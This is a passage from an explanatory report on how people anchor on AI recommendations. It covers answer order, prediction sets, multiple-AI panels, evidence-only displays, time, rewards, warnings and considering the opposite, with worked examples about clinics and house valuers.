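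The trainee teachers and the veterinary radiologists didn't have this problem, because the recommendations shown to the teachers were fixed texts and the radiologists' AI analysed only the images. Their results may therefore overstate how well answering first works with a chat assistant that receives the user's answer.

### Placing the AI's answer before or after other evidence

An employer also has to decide whether to show the AI's answer before or after other evidence. A valuer, for example, might see the software's figure before or after the recent sales. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *First Impressions*, with 278 people in the United States who rated four Amazon products. Everyone first rated each product from its description alone. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, rated the product again, saw the other source and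 gave a final rating.

The summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Some summaries were positive and others negative, but the researchers didn't classify them as right or wrong.

This experiment doesn't compare AI-first with person-first work, because everyone had already given a rating. The smaller effect of late summaries may also be reasonable, since a summary adds less information once people have read some reviews. A better test of anchoring would compare the final ratings of people who read the same summary and reviews in different orders.

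The sensible precaution is to show the valuer the recent sales before the software's figure, particularly if the software based its figure on those sales. The valuer can then notice any poor comparisons before the figure makes them seem convincing.

### Finding the break-even point

Whether person-first work reduces errors overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an employer has measured accuracy in both orders. Let G be the accuracy that person-first work gains when the AI is wrong, and L the accuracy it loses when the AI is right. If all errors cost the same, person-first work is better when the AI is wrong in more than this share of cases:

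break-even share = L / (L + G)

The table applies the formula to the two experiments that reported final accuracy for both right and wrong advice in both orders. The radiologists' figures cover only the findings they usually agree about.

| | Trainee teachers | Veterinary radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: AI-first accuracy | 37.3% | 62% |
| AI wrong: person-first accuracy | 53.5% | 66% |
| AI right: AI-first accuracy | 66.2% | 96% |
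| AI right: person-first accuracy | 65.2% | 94% |
| Break-even share of wrong AI answers | 6% | 33% |

The radiologists' AI was wrong about only 6 percent of all findings, well below their break-even share. This fits their overall results, in which the AI-first group was slightly more accurate. The trainees' AI was wrong half the time, so answering first was clearly better for them, but few employers would keep using an AI that was wrong that often.

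The break-even shares are very uncertain. The data are consistent with the trainees having done 12 points worse with person-first work when the AI was right, in which case their break-even share would be 43 percent instead of 6 percent. An employer should therefore measure G and L on its own closed cases before relying on the formula.

### Choosing an order for a particular job

Until an employer has those measurements, the following table gives a starting point.

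| Condition | Reasons to try person-first | Reasons to show the AI's answer early |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | It is often wrong, or nobody has tested it on this kind of case | Tests show that it is rarely wrong on this kind of case |
| Cost of errors | Accepting the AI's mistakes costs more than rejecting its good advice | Rejecting its good advice costs more |
| Time available | People have time to consider the case twice | A delay could do harm |
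| User skill | People can usually give a reasonable answer alone | A first answer would be little more than a guess |

The row about skill is based mainly on reasoning. Yan found similar benefits from answering first among undergraduate and master's students, but both groups were still in training. The extra time needed to answer first also varies. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both orders. In the trial with American doctors, person-first cases took 57 seconds longer on average, a difference that chance could explain. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

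When the rows point in different directions, the employer has to put numbers on them. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 X-rays a month, and its AI is wrong about 100 of them. The clinic tests both orders on old cases and gets these results:

| | AI-first errors | Person-first errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 X-rays where the AI is wrong | 60 | 45 |
| 900 X-rays where the AI is right | 90 | 117 |
| Total | 150 | 162 |

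Having the person answer first prevents 15 errors when the AI is wrong but adds 27 when the AI is right. If every error is equally serious, the clinic should show the AI's answer first.

Suppose the 15 prevented errors are missed pneumonias, and the 27 added ones are false alarms that clinicians refused to drop when the AI correctly disagreed. The clinic considers a missed pneumonia three times as serious as a false alarm. Having clinicians answer first prevents harm equal to 45 false alarms and adds 27 false alarms, so the net benefit is equal to avoiding 18 false alarms.

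If having the person answer first also adds a minute per X-ray, the clinic spends about 17 more hours a month to gain that benefit. That is a little under an hour for each reduction in harm equivalent to preventing one false alarm. Having the person answer first is worthwhile if the clinic would spend that much time to prevent one false alarm. An emergency department with patients waiting might choose not to.

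The better order could also change when the supplier improves the AI. If the AI were wrong about only 50 X-rays a month and the clinicians' error rates stayed the same, having clinicians answer first would prevent 7.5 missed pneumonias, which count as much as 22.5 false alarms, but would add 28.5 false alarms. The clinic should then show the AI's answer first, even before counting the extra time it takes for clinicians to answer first.

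## Replacing the single recommendation with several options or with evidence

Changing when the AI's answer appears still leaves clinicians with one answer to copy. A clinic could also change what the software shows. It could list several possible diagnoses, display the answers of several AI systems, set out the case for and against a diagnosis, or only summarise the findings. Each option in this list gives people less of a conclusion to copy than the one before. That should weaken the anchor, but it also makes correct answers harder to copy.

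### How software builds a list with a chosen chance of being right

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability, called its coverage. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction. Suppose a clinic's software gives every X-ray a probability for each of four diagnoses, and the clinic wants 90 percent coverage:

1. The clinic takes 19 old X-rays with known diagnoses. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the right diagnosis, so a high score means the software did badly.
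2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the 18th, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose that score is 0.80.
3. For a new X-ray, the software lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 20 percent.

If the software gives pneumonia 55 percent, heart failure 30, chronic lung disease 10 and healthy lungs 5, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 93 percent, the list contains only pneumonia.

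The method works because, if the new X-ray is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the old scores. It therefore falls in the first 18 places 90 percent of the time. A real clinic would use hundreds of old X-rays, because a threshold based on 19 could be far off by chance.

The 90 percent is an average. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 98 percent of 800 easy X-rays and 58 percent of 200 hard ones, overall coverage is still 90 percent, and clinicians would be wrong to trust the lists equally for both. The guarantee can fail when the clinic buys a new scanner.

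If an AI lists two possible diagnoses, the clinician has to look at the X-ray to choose between them, which should weaken the anchor. But a list of one is an ordinary recommendation, and the clinician may never think of a diagnosis missing from the list. For house prices, the equivalent of a list is a range, such as 325,000 to 395,000. A valuer can easily find the middle, 360,000, and may still anchor on that.

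### What people did with the lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some worked alone, some always saw the software's three likeliest answers, and some saw conformal lists, which were shorter when the software's confidence was higher. Both kinds of list included the correct answer about equally often.

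People with conformal lists were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59 percent right, compared with 55 percent for people who always saw three answers. The lists didn't consistently make people faster or slower.

The experiment doesn't show that a list weakens an anchor, because no group always saw a single recommendation. Conformal lists helped most when they contained only one answer, so part of their advantage came from giving people a single recommendation when the software was confident. Babbar and colleagues compared lists with single answers in 2022, but Cresswell and colleagues point out that Babbar's team hand-picked images to highlight certain cases, such as those where the single answer was wrong.

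We also don't know how people did when the list left out the right answer, because Cresswell and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for those cases. On the emotion task, people read that the list had a 92 percent chance of containing the answer, and they chose from it 92 percent of the time. Someone who chose an answer outside the list at random 8 percent of the time would produce the same match, so it doesn't show that people noticed when the right answer was missing. For some objects that the software recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets, people with lists tended to do worse than people without help.

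### Forcing people to choose from the list

An employer could also require people to choose from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with 2,751 people who identified animals and objects in distorted images. Some had to choose from the list, while others could pick "Other" and give a different answer. The restricted group was more accurate at every coverage level that gave competitive results.

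This is surprising, because requiring people to choose from the list guarantees a mistake whenever the right answer isn't on it. Presumably, people who were free to answer outside the list more often passed over a right answer on it than found one that was missing from it. People working alone were right 76 percent of the time and the software 85 percent, so their reasons for rejecting the listed answers were often poor.

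Coverage matters when people must choose from the list. With higher coverage, fewer lists omit the right answer, but the lists are longer and the choice is harder. The table illustrates this trade-off. Its figures are invented and based on the assumption that people working alone would have been right in half of the cases where the list omits the right answer.

| Coverage | Accuracy when the list contains the right answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers lost per 1,000 cases |
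|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 50 |
| 95% | 92% | 87.4% | 25 |
| 99% | 86% | 85.1% | 5 |

A clinic that wants the highest accuracy would choose 95 percent coverage, while one that mainly wants to avoid turning correct diagnoses into wrong ones might choose 99 percent.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports such a trade-off in data from two human experiments. It also gives a way to estimate the lost right answers before anyone uses the system. The clinic needs only old cases that people diagnosed alone and the lists the software would have shown for them. If clinicians had been right about 700 of 1,000 X-rays, and the lists would have left out the right diagnosis for 30 of those 700, the estimated harm is 3 percent of all cases.

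That estimate assumes that a list containing the right diagnosis never misleads someone who would have found it alone, and no experiment can check this. Straitouri and colleagues offer a weaker assumption that experiments can check, under which the true harm lies between two limits. The lower limit is still 3 percent. The upper limit adds every case in which the clinician working alone was wrong but the list contained the right diagnosis. If there were 260 such cases, the harm could be anywhere from 3 to 29 percent, a range too wide to be reassuring.

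Forcing a choice from a list of options is also hard to justify when a professional is responsible for the answer. A clinician who sees that the right diagnosis isn't on the list would have to approve a wrong one.

### How a ranked list brings back the single anchor

A hurried clinician who sees "1. Pneumonia, 2. Heart failure" can take the first line, and the list then works like a single recommendation. Cresswell and colleagues avoided this by hiding the software's ranking and probabilities.

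People can do worse than the software when its list doesn't show which answer it ranks first. On the emotion task, the software's top answer was right 67 percent of the time, while people who saw conformal lists were right 59 percent of the time. They would have done better by always choosing the top answer, but they didn't know which one it was. On the task with names in sentences, the software's top answer was also right more often than the people who had its help.

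*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related criticism that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A list with pneumonia and heart failure looks the same whether the software gave them 55 and 30 percent or 40 and 38 percent, though a clinician might treat the patient differently in each case. Displaying the probabilities would solve this, but it would also show which diagnosis the software ranked first.

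A clinic can measure the effect of position by shuffling the software's lists of possible diagnoses and telling clinicians that the order is random. If they choose heart failure 50 percent of the time when it comes first and 35 percent when it comes second, being listed first adds 15 percentage points. To find out whether the software's ranking is worth displaying, the clinic should compare shuffled lists with ranked ones, separately for X-rays where the software's top answer is right and those where it is wrong.

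### Asking several AI systems

Several advisers can give different answers or all give the same one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, read each AI's prediction and reasons in turn, and answered again. Every AI was right 70 percent of the time, and people's first answers were right 64 percent of the time.

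On the income task, people with three AIs ended up 73.7 percent accurate, compared with 70.6 percent for people with one. Having three AIs instead of one also improved accuracy on the dating task, but made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Having five instead of one didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

The improvement with three AIs may reflect better advice. If three AIs are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. These AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their majority was probably less accurate than that, but it could still have been more accurate than a single AI.

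How people responded depended on whether the three AIs agreed. This table covers cases in which the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Three AIs | Switched when the majority was right | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All agreed | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | All agreed | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 75% |
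| Dating | All agreed | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 65% |

When the AIs disagreed, people were less likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. With a single AI, the income figures were 59 and 49 percent, so three AIs that agree can anchor people more strongly than one.

Following unanimous advice more readily was partly sensible. If three AIs are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their unanimous answer is right 93 percent of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right no more often than a single AI. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, and the AIs tend to agree on clearer cases, so the table mixes the effect of agreement with the effect of easier cases. The figures for wrong unanimous advice come from few cases per person.

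Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of the switching to pressure to conform, and some participants wrote that repeated similar opinions felt pressuring. But average ratings of pressure stayed below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups, which could be chance. Most participants may simply have gone by how many opinions favored each answer.

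Tsuchiya and Baba recommend displaying minority views because a single dissenter among five AIs made people less likely to follow the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks. But on the reoffending task, people switched to correct advice 35 percent of the time when one AI dissented, compared with 68 percent when all five agreed. The dissent didn't detectably increase the share who kept a correct answer against wrong advice. When the AIs split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones on any task.

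Three runs of the same model can agree because they all make the same mistake, so an employer who wants a second AI opinion should look for a system with different training data. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can cheaply copy an AI to create an "artificial majority".

### Setting out the case for and against

The split panels also gave people arguments on both sides, because each AI explained its prediction. A clinic can provide these deliberately with one system. A dissenting display adds an argument against the AI's recommendation. A contrasting display gives an argument for each possible answer without showing which one the AI favours. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Miller's "evaluative AI", in which the software helps people assess their own hypotheses instead of solving the problem for them.

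If selective accessibility explains anchoring, these displays should help by supplying facts that the anchor keeps people from thinking of, such as the damp cellar. They also don't depend on people having the knowledge, or making the effort, to find counter-arguments themselves.

The drawback is that a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. If an AI's recommendations are right for 950 of 1,000 X-rays, a dissenting display will show an argument against the right diagnosis 950 times. Giving both sides equal space also hides that one is far more likely to be right. The split panels suggest the same danger, since people who read reasons on both sides resisted more wrong advice but also more right advice. The panels are only an indirect test, because people could also see which side had the majority.

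These displays look more suitable where both options are defensible. In Anthropic's experiment with data analysts, described earlier, a coin toss decided which method the agent argued for, and most analysts chose that method. An agent that gave the best case for both methods would not favor either. Researchers could test this by showing both arguments, in random order, to a randomly chosen half of the analysts.

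### Showing the evidence without a recommendation

Mastrianni and colleagues went further and tested showing only the facts, without arguments. Surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six American healthcare organisations heard descriptions of 12 injured children. Under time pressure, they decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The analysis covered 34 clinicians and 816 decisions.

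In some cases the clinicians had no AI support. In others, a screen collected the findings as the clinicians heard them and highlighted any abnormal findings and changes in vital signs. In the rest, the same screen added a recommendation about each treatment at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds of a right decision, as a ratio | Plausible range |
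|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Only the middle row's comparison was statistically significant, so the experiment supports using the combination over using no AI. It doesn't show that information alone is useless, or that adding the recommendation helps.

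The timing of the answers makes it even less certain how much the recommendation contributed. Clinicians often settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64 percent of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55 percent of the time in the cases with information alone, although clinicians had seen the same help up to that point. Part of this gap arises because people who corrected an early answer after seeing the recommendation were no longer counted as answering early. But only about 15 people made such a change after a right recommendation, compared with more than 300 early answers. Chance, or the expectation of a recommendation, may explain much of the rest.

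The recommendations changed few decisions in either direction. When clinicians had already chosen wrongly and then saw a right recommendation, they switched to the right answer in 15 of 66 decisions (23 percent). When they had chosen rightly and then saw a wrong recommendation, they switched to the wrong answer in 2 of 31 (6 percent). The 6 percent figure rests on only two switches. It is also weak evidence about screens that show the recommendation from the start, because most of these clinicians had in effect answered before seeing it.

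Withholding the recommendation may help people learn, even if it doesn't make their immediate decisions more accurate. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more from AI explanations without recommendations than from no AI. People who received recommendations after deciding showed no such gain. An employer who trains junior staff might therefore accept somewhat worse decisions during training.

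Evidence can still anchor people, because somebody has to select it. One surgical resident worried that the summary might emphasise the wrong information. A valuer who is shown three expensive sales nearby could still arrive at 360,000, even if the software hides that figure. An employer could check for this by randomly assigning valuers different sets of equally relevant sales for the same closed case.

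A clinic could also hide the AI's answer only when it is likely to do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Withholding potentially harmful predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Real software wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would hide some right answers and display some wrong ones.

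### Choosing a display and testing it

The experiments don't point to one best display. These suggestions rest partly on reasoning from how each display works.

| Situation | Display to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's top answer is often wrong, but the right one is usually among its next few | A prediction set in random order | People rejecting top answers that were right |
| Two systems with different training data are available | Both answers, shown separately | Mistakes that both systems make |
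| Several options are defensible | The best case for each | Weak options that sound convincing |
| People judge well once they have the facts, but the facts are hard to keep track of | A summary of the findings | A one-sided selection, and the loss of good recommendations |
| The AI is rarely wrong and clearly more accurate than its users | The single recommendation | Harmful switches |

The employer can test a new display by adapting the earlier checklist and randomly assigning staff to the current screen or the new one, with the same software behind both. If the new screen also asks people to answer before they see the software's output, the employer can't tell which change affected the results. The employer should record the software's top answer even when the screen hides it, so that it can compare how staff did when the software was right and when it was wrong.

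A prediction set needs three groups of cases, because the right answer can be on the list without being the software's top answer. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 X-rays and gets these results:

| X-rays | Accuracy with a single recommendation | Accuracy with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 850 where the top answer is right | 90% | 88% |
| 100 where the top answer is wrong but the list contains the right one | 40% | 65% |
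| 50 where the list omits the right answer | 40% | 36% |
| **Right diagnoses in total** | **825** | **831** |

The list helps greatly with the second group, but the clinic gains only six correct diagnoses overall. If accuracy in the first group fell by one more percentage point, the clinic would lose another 8.5 correct diagnoses, and the single recommendation would be better. A test that included only the AI's mistakes would have made the list look clearly better.

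## Using time, rewards, warnings and counter-arguments

An employer who keeps showing people a single AI recommendation could still give them more time, pay them for accuracy, warn them about anchoring, or ask them why the AI might be wrong.

### What each measure should do

The likely effect of each measure depends on why people stay close to the AI's answer. The entries below are partly inferences from the two main explanations for this behavior.

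| Measure | If people adjust too little | If they recall one-sided evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Answers move further from the AI's, if people know which way to go | Helps only if people spend the time looking for other facts |
| Rewards for accuracy | The same as more time | The same as more time |
| A general warning | People may adjust further, but they have to guess how far | Little help, because a warning brings no missing facts to mind |
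| Reasons why the AI may be wrong | Helps by showing which way to adjust | Helps by bringing the missing facts to mind |

A valuer who simply copies the software's 360,000 needs to start thinking about the house again, and any of the four might prompt that.

### More time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether extra seconds help people reject wrong AI advice. In the first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They practised on 15 students and read that the AI was 85 percent accurate, which was true of the practice cases. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions in cases where they expected people to know enough to notice, which lowered its accuracy to 58 percent.

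Each person had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine students, and couldn't move on early. People disagreed with 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10 percent of the other predictions, however long they had.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. Given the trend's margin of error, 15 extra seconds could raise disagreement by anything from 1.5 to 27 percentage points. Collins points out that the researchers ran only one statistical test of the pattern, that the result barely reached significance, and that they hadn't registered their analysis in advance. He also suspects an error in the 10 percent figure, which he finds unbelievably low.

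Collins's other objection is that disagreement with the AI was the only sign of adjustment. People may have started from the AI's answer and moved away from it, or they may have accepted it unless they saw a clear reason not to. Either way, they would disagree more often if they had longer to look. Extra time might also have made people better at the task, with or without an AI. A group working alone for 10 and 25 seconds would have shown how much of the increase came from that.

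The second experiment had 479 participants and did include a group without AI. The researchers trained a new AI without three useful facts about each student that participants could see, such as weekly study hours. Participants again read that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but it was right only about 60 percent of the time. Its confidence was low for half of the 40 students, and some groups got more time for those students.

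| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy on all students | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | About 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if sure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 25 if unsure, 10 if sure | 61.9% | 43.8% |

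More time alone barely improved accuracy in this experiment. People who had 25 seconds for the students the AI was unsure about were about as accurate as people who had 18, and far less accurate than people who had 25 seconds and no AI. Accuracy improved only in the group that also saw a label showing the AI's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the time, because no group saw the label with equal time for every student.

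Even the group with the label was only 0.4 points more accurate overall than the equal-time group. The AI was both unsure and wrong about roughly a quarter of the students, and being 7 points more accurate on those should have raised the group's total accuracy by nearly 2 points, so it must have done slightly worse on the other students. Collins noticed the same trade-off across the groups. Whenever people followed wrong advice less often, they also followed right advice less often.

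Giving people extra time only on doubtful cases may also have reduced their trust in the AI. People who got more time without the label agreed with 84 percent of the AI's confident predictions, compared with 88 percent in the equal-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was.

Other evidence gives little reason to expect more from extra time. The time limits in the experiments with river lengths and general-knowledge questions had no detectable effect on anchoring, and the countdown in the pathology experiment didn't make harmful switches more common. A clinic that wants to try extra time should probably start with the cases where its software has low confidence, and tell clinicians why they have longer. Adding 15 seconds to each of 1,000 X-rays takes more than four hours, while adding it to only 200 low-confidence ones takes 50 minutes.

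### Rewards for accuracy

A bonus should make people adjust further from an anchor only if they know which way to go. Simmons and colleagues also measured whether people thought they had adjusted too little. They asked students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after seeing a figure of 1,200 miles. Of the students who had to decide for themselves whether the true distance was more or less than that, 27 percent thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 51 percent of those who read that it was less.

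In another experiment, 249 students answered ten general-knowledge questions with high or low anchors, and some could win $100 for being the most accurate. The prize reduced the anchoring effect on all ten questions when students knew which way to adjust, but made no detectable difference when they didn't. Knowing the direction also helped in itself, lowering the average anchoring index from 0.51 to 0.32.

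Rewards move people further from an anchor when it is so wrong that they can tell which way to adjust. Simmons and colleagues let 127 students revise their answers for a chance to win a $50 gift certificate. Students moved 0.26 standard deviations further from implausible anchors, such as 50°F for the average August temperature in Phoenix, but 0.07 back towards plausible ones. *Effects of Accuracy Motivation and Anchoring on Metacomprehension Judgment and Accuracy* reports a similar pattern in two studies of how people judge their own understanding. Rewards moved people further from an anchor of 95 percent for other people's performance, but not from one of 55 percent, where the right direction was less certain.

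Good software mostly produces plausible figures, so a bonus would probably help least with the errors that are hardest to notice. It is more likely to help if the employer tells valuers about any known bias in the software, such as a tendency to overvalue houses on main roads.

Paying for accuracy can also encourage copying. If the software is usually closer to the sale price than the valuer is, a valuer who wants the bonus may do best by entering the software's figure. That may suit the employer, unless the valuer's job is to find the cases where the software is wrong.

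Money only partly changed behaviour in the experiments with AI advice described earlier. In the film experiments, most people still gave an answer after seeing the AI's, despite the ten-cent penalty, and Shaw and Nave found that rewards didn't remove "cognitive surrender".

### Warnings

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested unusually direct warnings about anchoring on 408 students. The students estimated how many doctors the local phone book listed. All but a control group first copied an ID number and compared it with the number of doctors. Seven groups also read that a number in their heads could influence their answers and that they should try to prevent this.

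The seven warnings differed in content and timing. One did not mention the direction of the effect, one falsely claimed that large numbers lower people's estimates, and the others correctly said that large numbers raise them. Some groups read the warning before they saw the ID number, and others read it afterwards. People in one group read it only after estimating, and could then change their answers.

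No warning removed the effect. The control group's average estimate was 219 doctors. Three groups that read a correct warning before comparing the ID number with the number of doctors averaged between 487 and 539. The group with the false warning averaged 641, so people seemed to correct in the direction their warning described. Students who read the warning after estimating also lowered their answers, but not enough to remove the effect.

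Wilson and colleagues explain that to correct a bias, people must be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answers. Even the correct warnings couldn't provide the size, because nobody can feel how far a number has moved their own estimate. The students also thought the ID number had influenced other people more than themselves. Among those who said it had no effect on them, estimates still averaged 365, well above the control group's average.

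In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated three well-known studies with 657 people in total. They found no evidence that anchoring became weaker or stronger when people were warned about it or were given something else to think about at the same time.

Warnings about AI advice have had similar results. In the autocomplete experiments on political opinions, people's views shifted even when they learned that the AI was biased. The warning about COMPAS scores made no clear difference to accuracy, though accuracy was a poor measure of the warning's effect.

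A notice that AI can make mistakes gives a valuer even less information than the students had, because it doesn't show whether today's figure is too high, too low or right. The "low" confidence label in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment was more specific, since it marked particular predictions as doubtful. It may have helped for that reason, although people who saw it also had more time for those predictions.

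### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means thinking of reasons why the anchor is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, most with more than ten years of experience. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to each workplace and asked what the car was worth and whether it was worth repairing. He told some of the experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others that he thought it should sell for about 5,000. Before they gave their estimates, he asked half of them for arguments against his figure.

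The experts could inspect the car and knew its age and mileage, but the experimenter's figure still affected their valuations. Listing arguments against the figure reduced its effect. Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people estimated a Republican's chance of winning the next presidential election after seeing a number taken from their social security number. The anchor had a significant effect on people who gave no reason or a reason consistent with it, but not on people who gave a reason against it.

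The researchers took this as support for selective accessibility. They also considered whether politeness could explain the result with the car. A mechanic may hesitate to tell a possible customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and being asked for objections makes it easier to say so. A person judging an AI's answer has no customer to offend, so if politeness explained much of the benefit, asking for objections would help less with AI advice.

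The method could still work if selective accessibility is wrong, because an argument against the anchor also shows which way to adjust.

One of the experimenter's figures was deliberately too low and the other too high, so any argument against either one favoured a more accurate estimate. An AI's figure is often about right, so a valuer who has to argue against it may make a correct estimate worse, for example by lowering 300,000 to 280,000. It would be safer to ask the valuer for one reason why the house might be worth more than the software's figure and one why it might be worth less, or for a fact that the software doesn't have, such as the state of the cellar.

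### An AI that answers and an AI that asks questions

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, tested whether an AI could give the reminder. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the United States. In the anchoring task, participants said whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below a comparison number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number of births. They read that the comparison number was random. The true figure is about 9,900.

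One group had no AI. A second could click to chat with Google's Gemini. A third had easier access, though BIT describes this in two ways, as showing the AI's advice automatically and as requiring people to send it at least one message. The fourth had the same access as the third, but to a version instructed to withhold answers and ask questions, such as what the person was assuming or already knew.

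| Group | Rise in the median estimate with the high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23,600 | 0.47 |
| Optional access | 9,600 | 0.19 |
| Easier access | 800 | 0.02 |
| Reflective questions | 19,600 | 0.39 |

These figures come from BIT's regression results. The drop in the reflective group was small enough to be due to chance.

The random anchor had little effect on the third group's median estimates, which were roughly 8,800 with the low anchor and 9,700 with the high one, both close to the truth. Many people had probably replaced the random number with the AI's figure, so the result doesn't show that they had overcome anchoring. If the AI had said 30,000, they might have moved towards that instead.

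In another BIT task, people followed poor advice when choosing between magazine subscriptions. Half saw an extra option that was plainly worse than another at the same price. Without AI, adding this option made people 10 percentage points less likely to choose the cheap online subscription. In the group with easier access to AI, the drop was 30 points. BIT's testing found that the AI could identify the extra option as a sales trick and then recommend the subscription it was meant to sell.

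The reflective version is closer to considering the opposite, but its questions were general, while the mechanics had to argue against a specific figure. Many people may also have known too little about births for reflection to help.

Dropout makes all these comparisons less certain. Among people without AI, 6 percent did not finish, compared with 30 percent in the easier-access group and 35 percent in the reflective group. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about who left, some of the anchoring results could shrink substantially or reverse. Some staff will probably resent a chatbot that answers every question with another question.

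### Ranking the measures

This table ranks the measures by how well experiments with AI advice support them.

| Rank | Measure | With AI advice | In classic anchoring tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More time and a label for cases where the AI is unsure | Helped when the AI was unsure and wrong; no overall gain | Not applicable |
| 2 | More time alone | A barely significant benefit in a small experiment; almost none in a larger one | Time limits made no detectable difference |
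| 3 | Rewards for accuracy | Didn't remove the AI's influence | Help when people know which way to adjust |
| 4 | General warnings | Didn't remove the AI's influence on opinions | Didn't remove anchoring |
| Unranked | Considering the opposite | Indirect evidence only | Reduced anchoring among car experts |

Considering the opposite is unranked because its direct support comes only from classic anchoring tasks. The advice to combine rewards with a known direction has the same limitation. In those tasks, considering the opposite has worked better than general warnings, and it is easy to try. An employer could add the two questions about higher and lower prices to a random half of the valuers' forms and use closed cases to check whether their valuations improve. Most of those cases should be ones where the software was about right, since those are the ones where the questions could make valuations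 worse.
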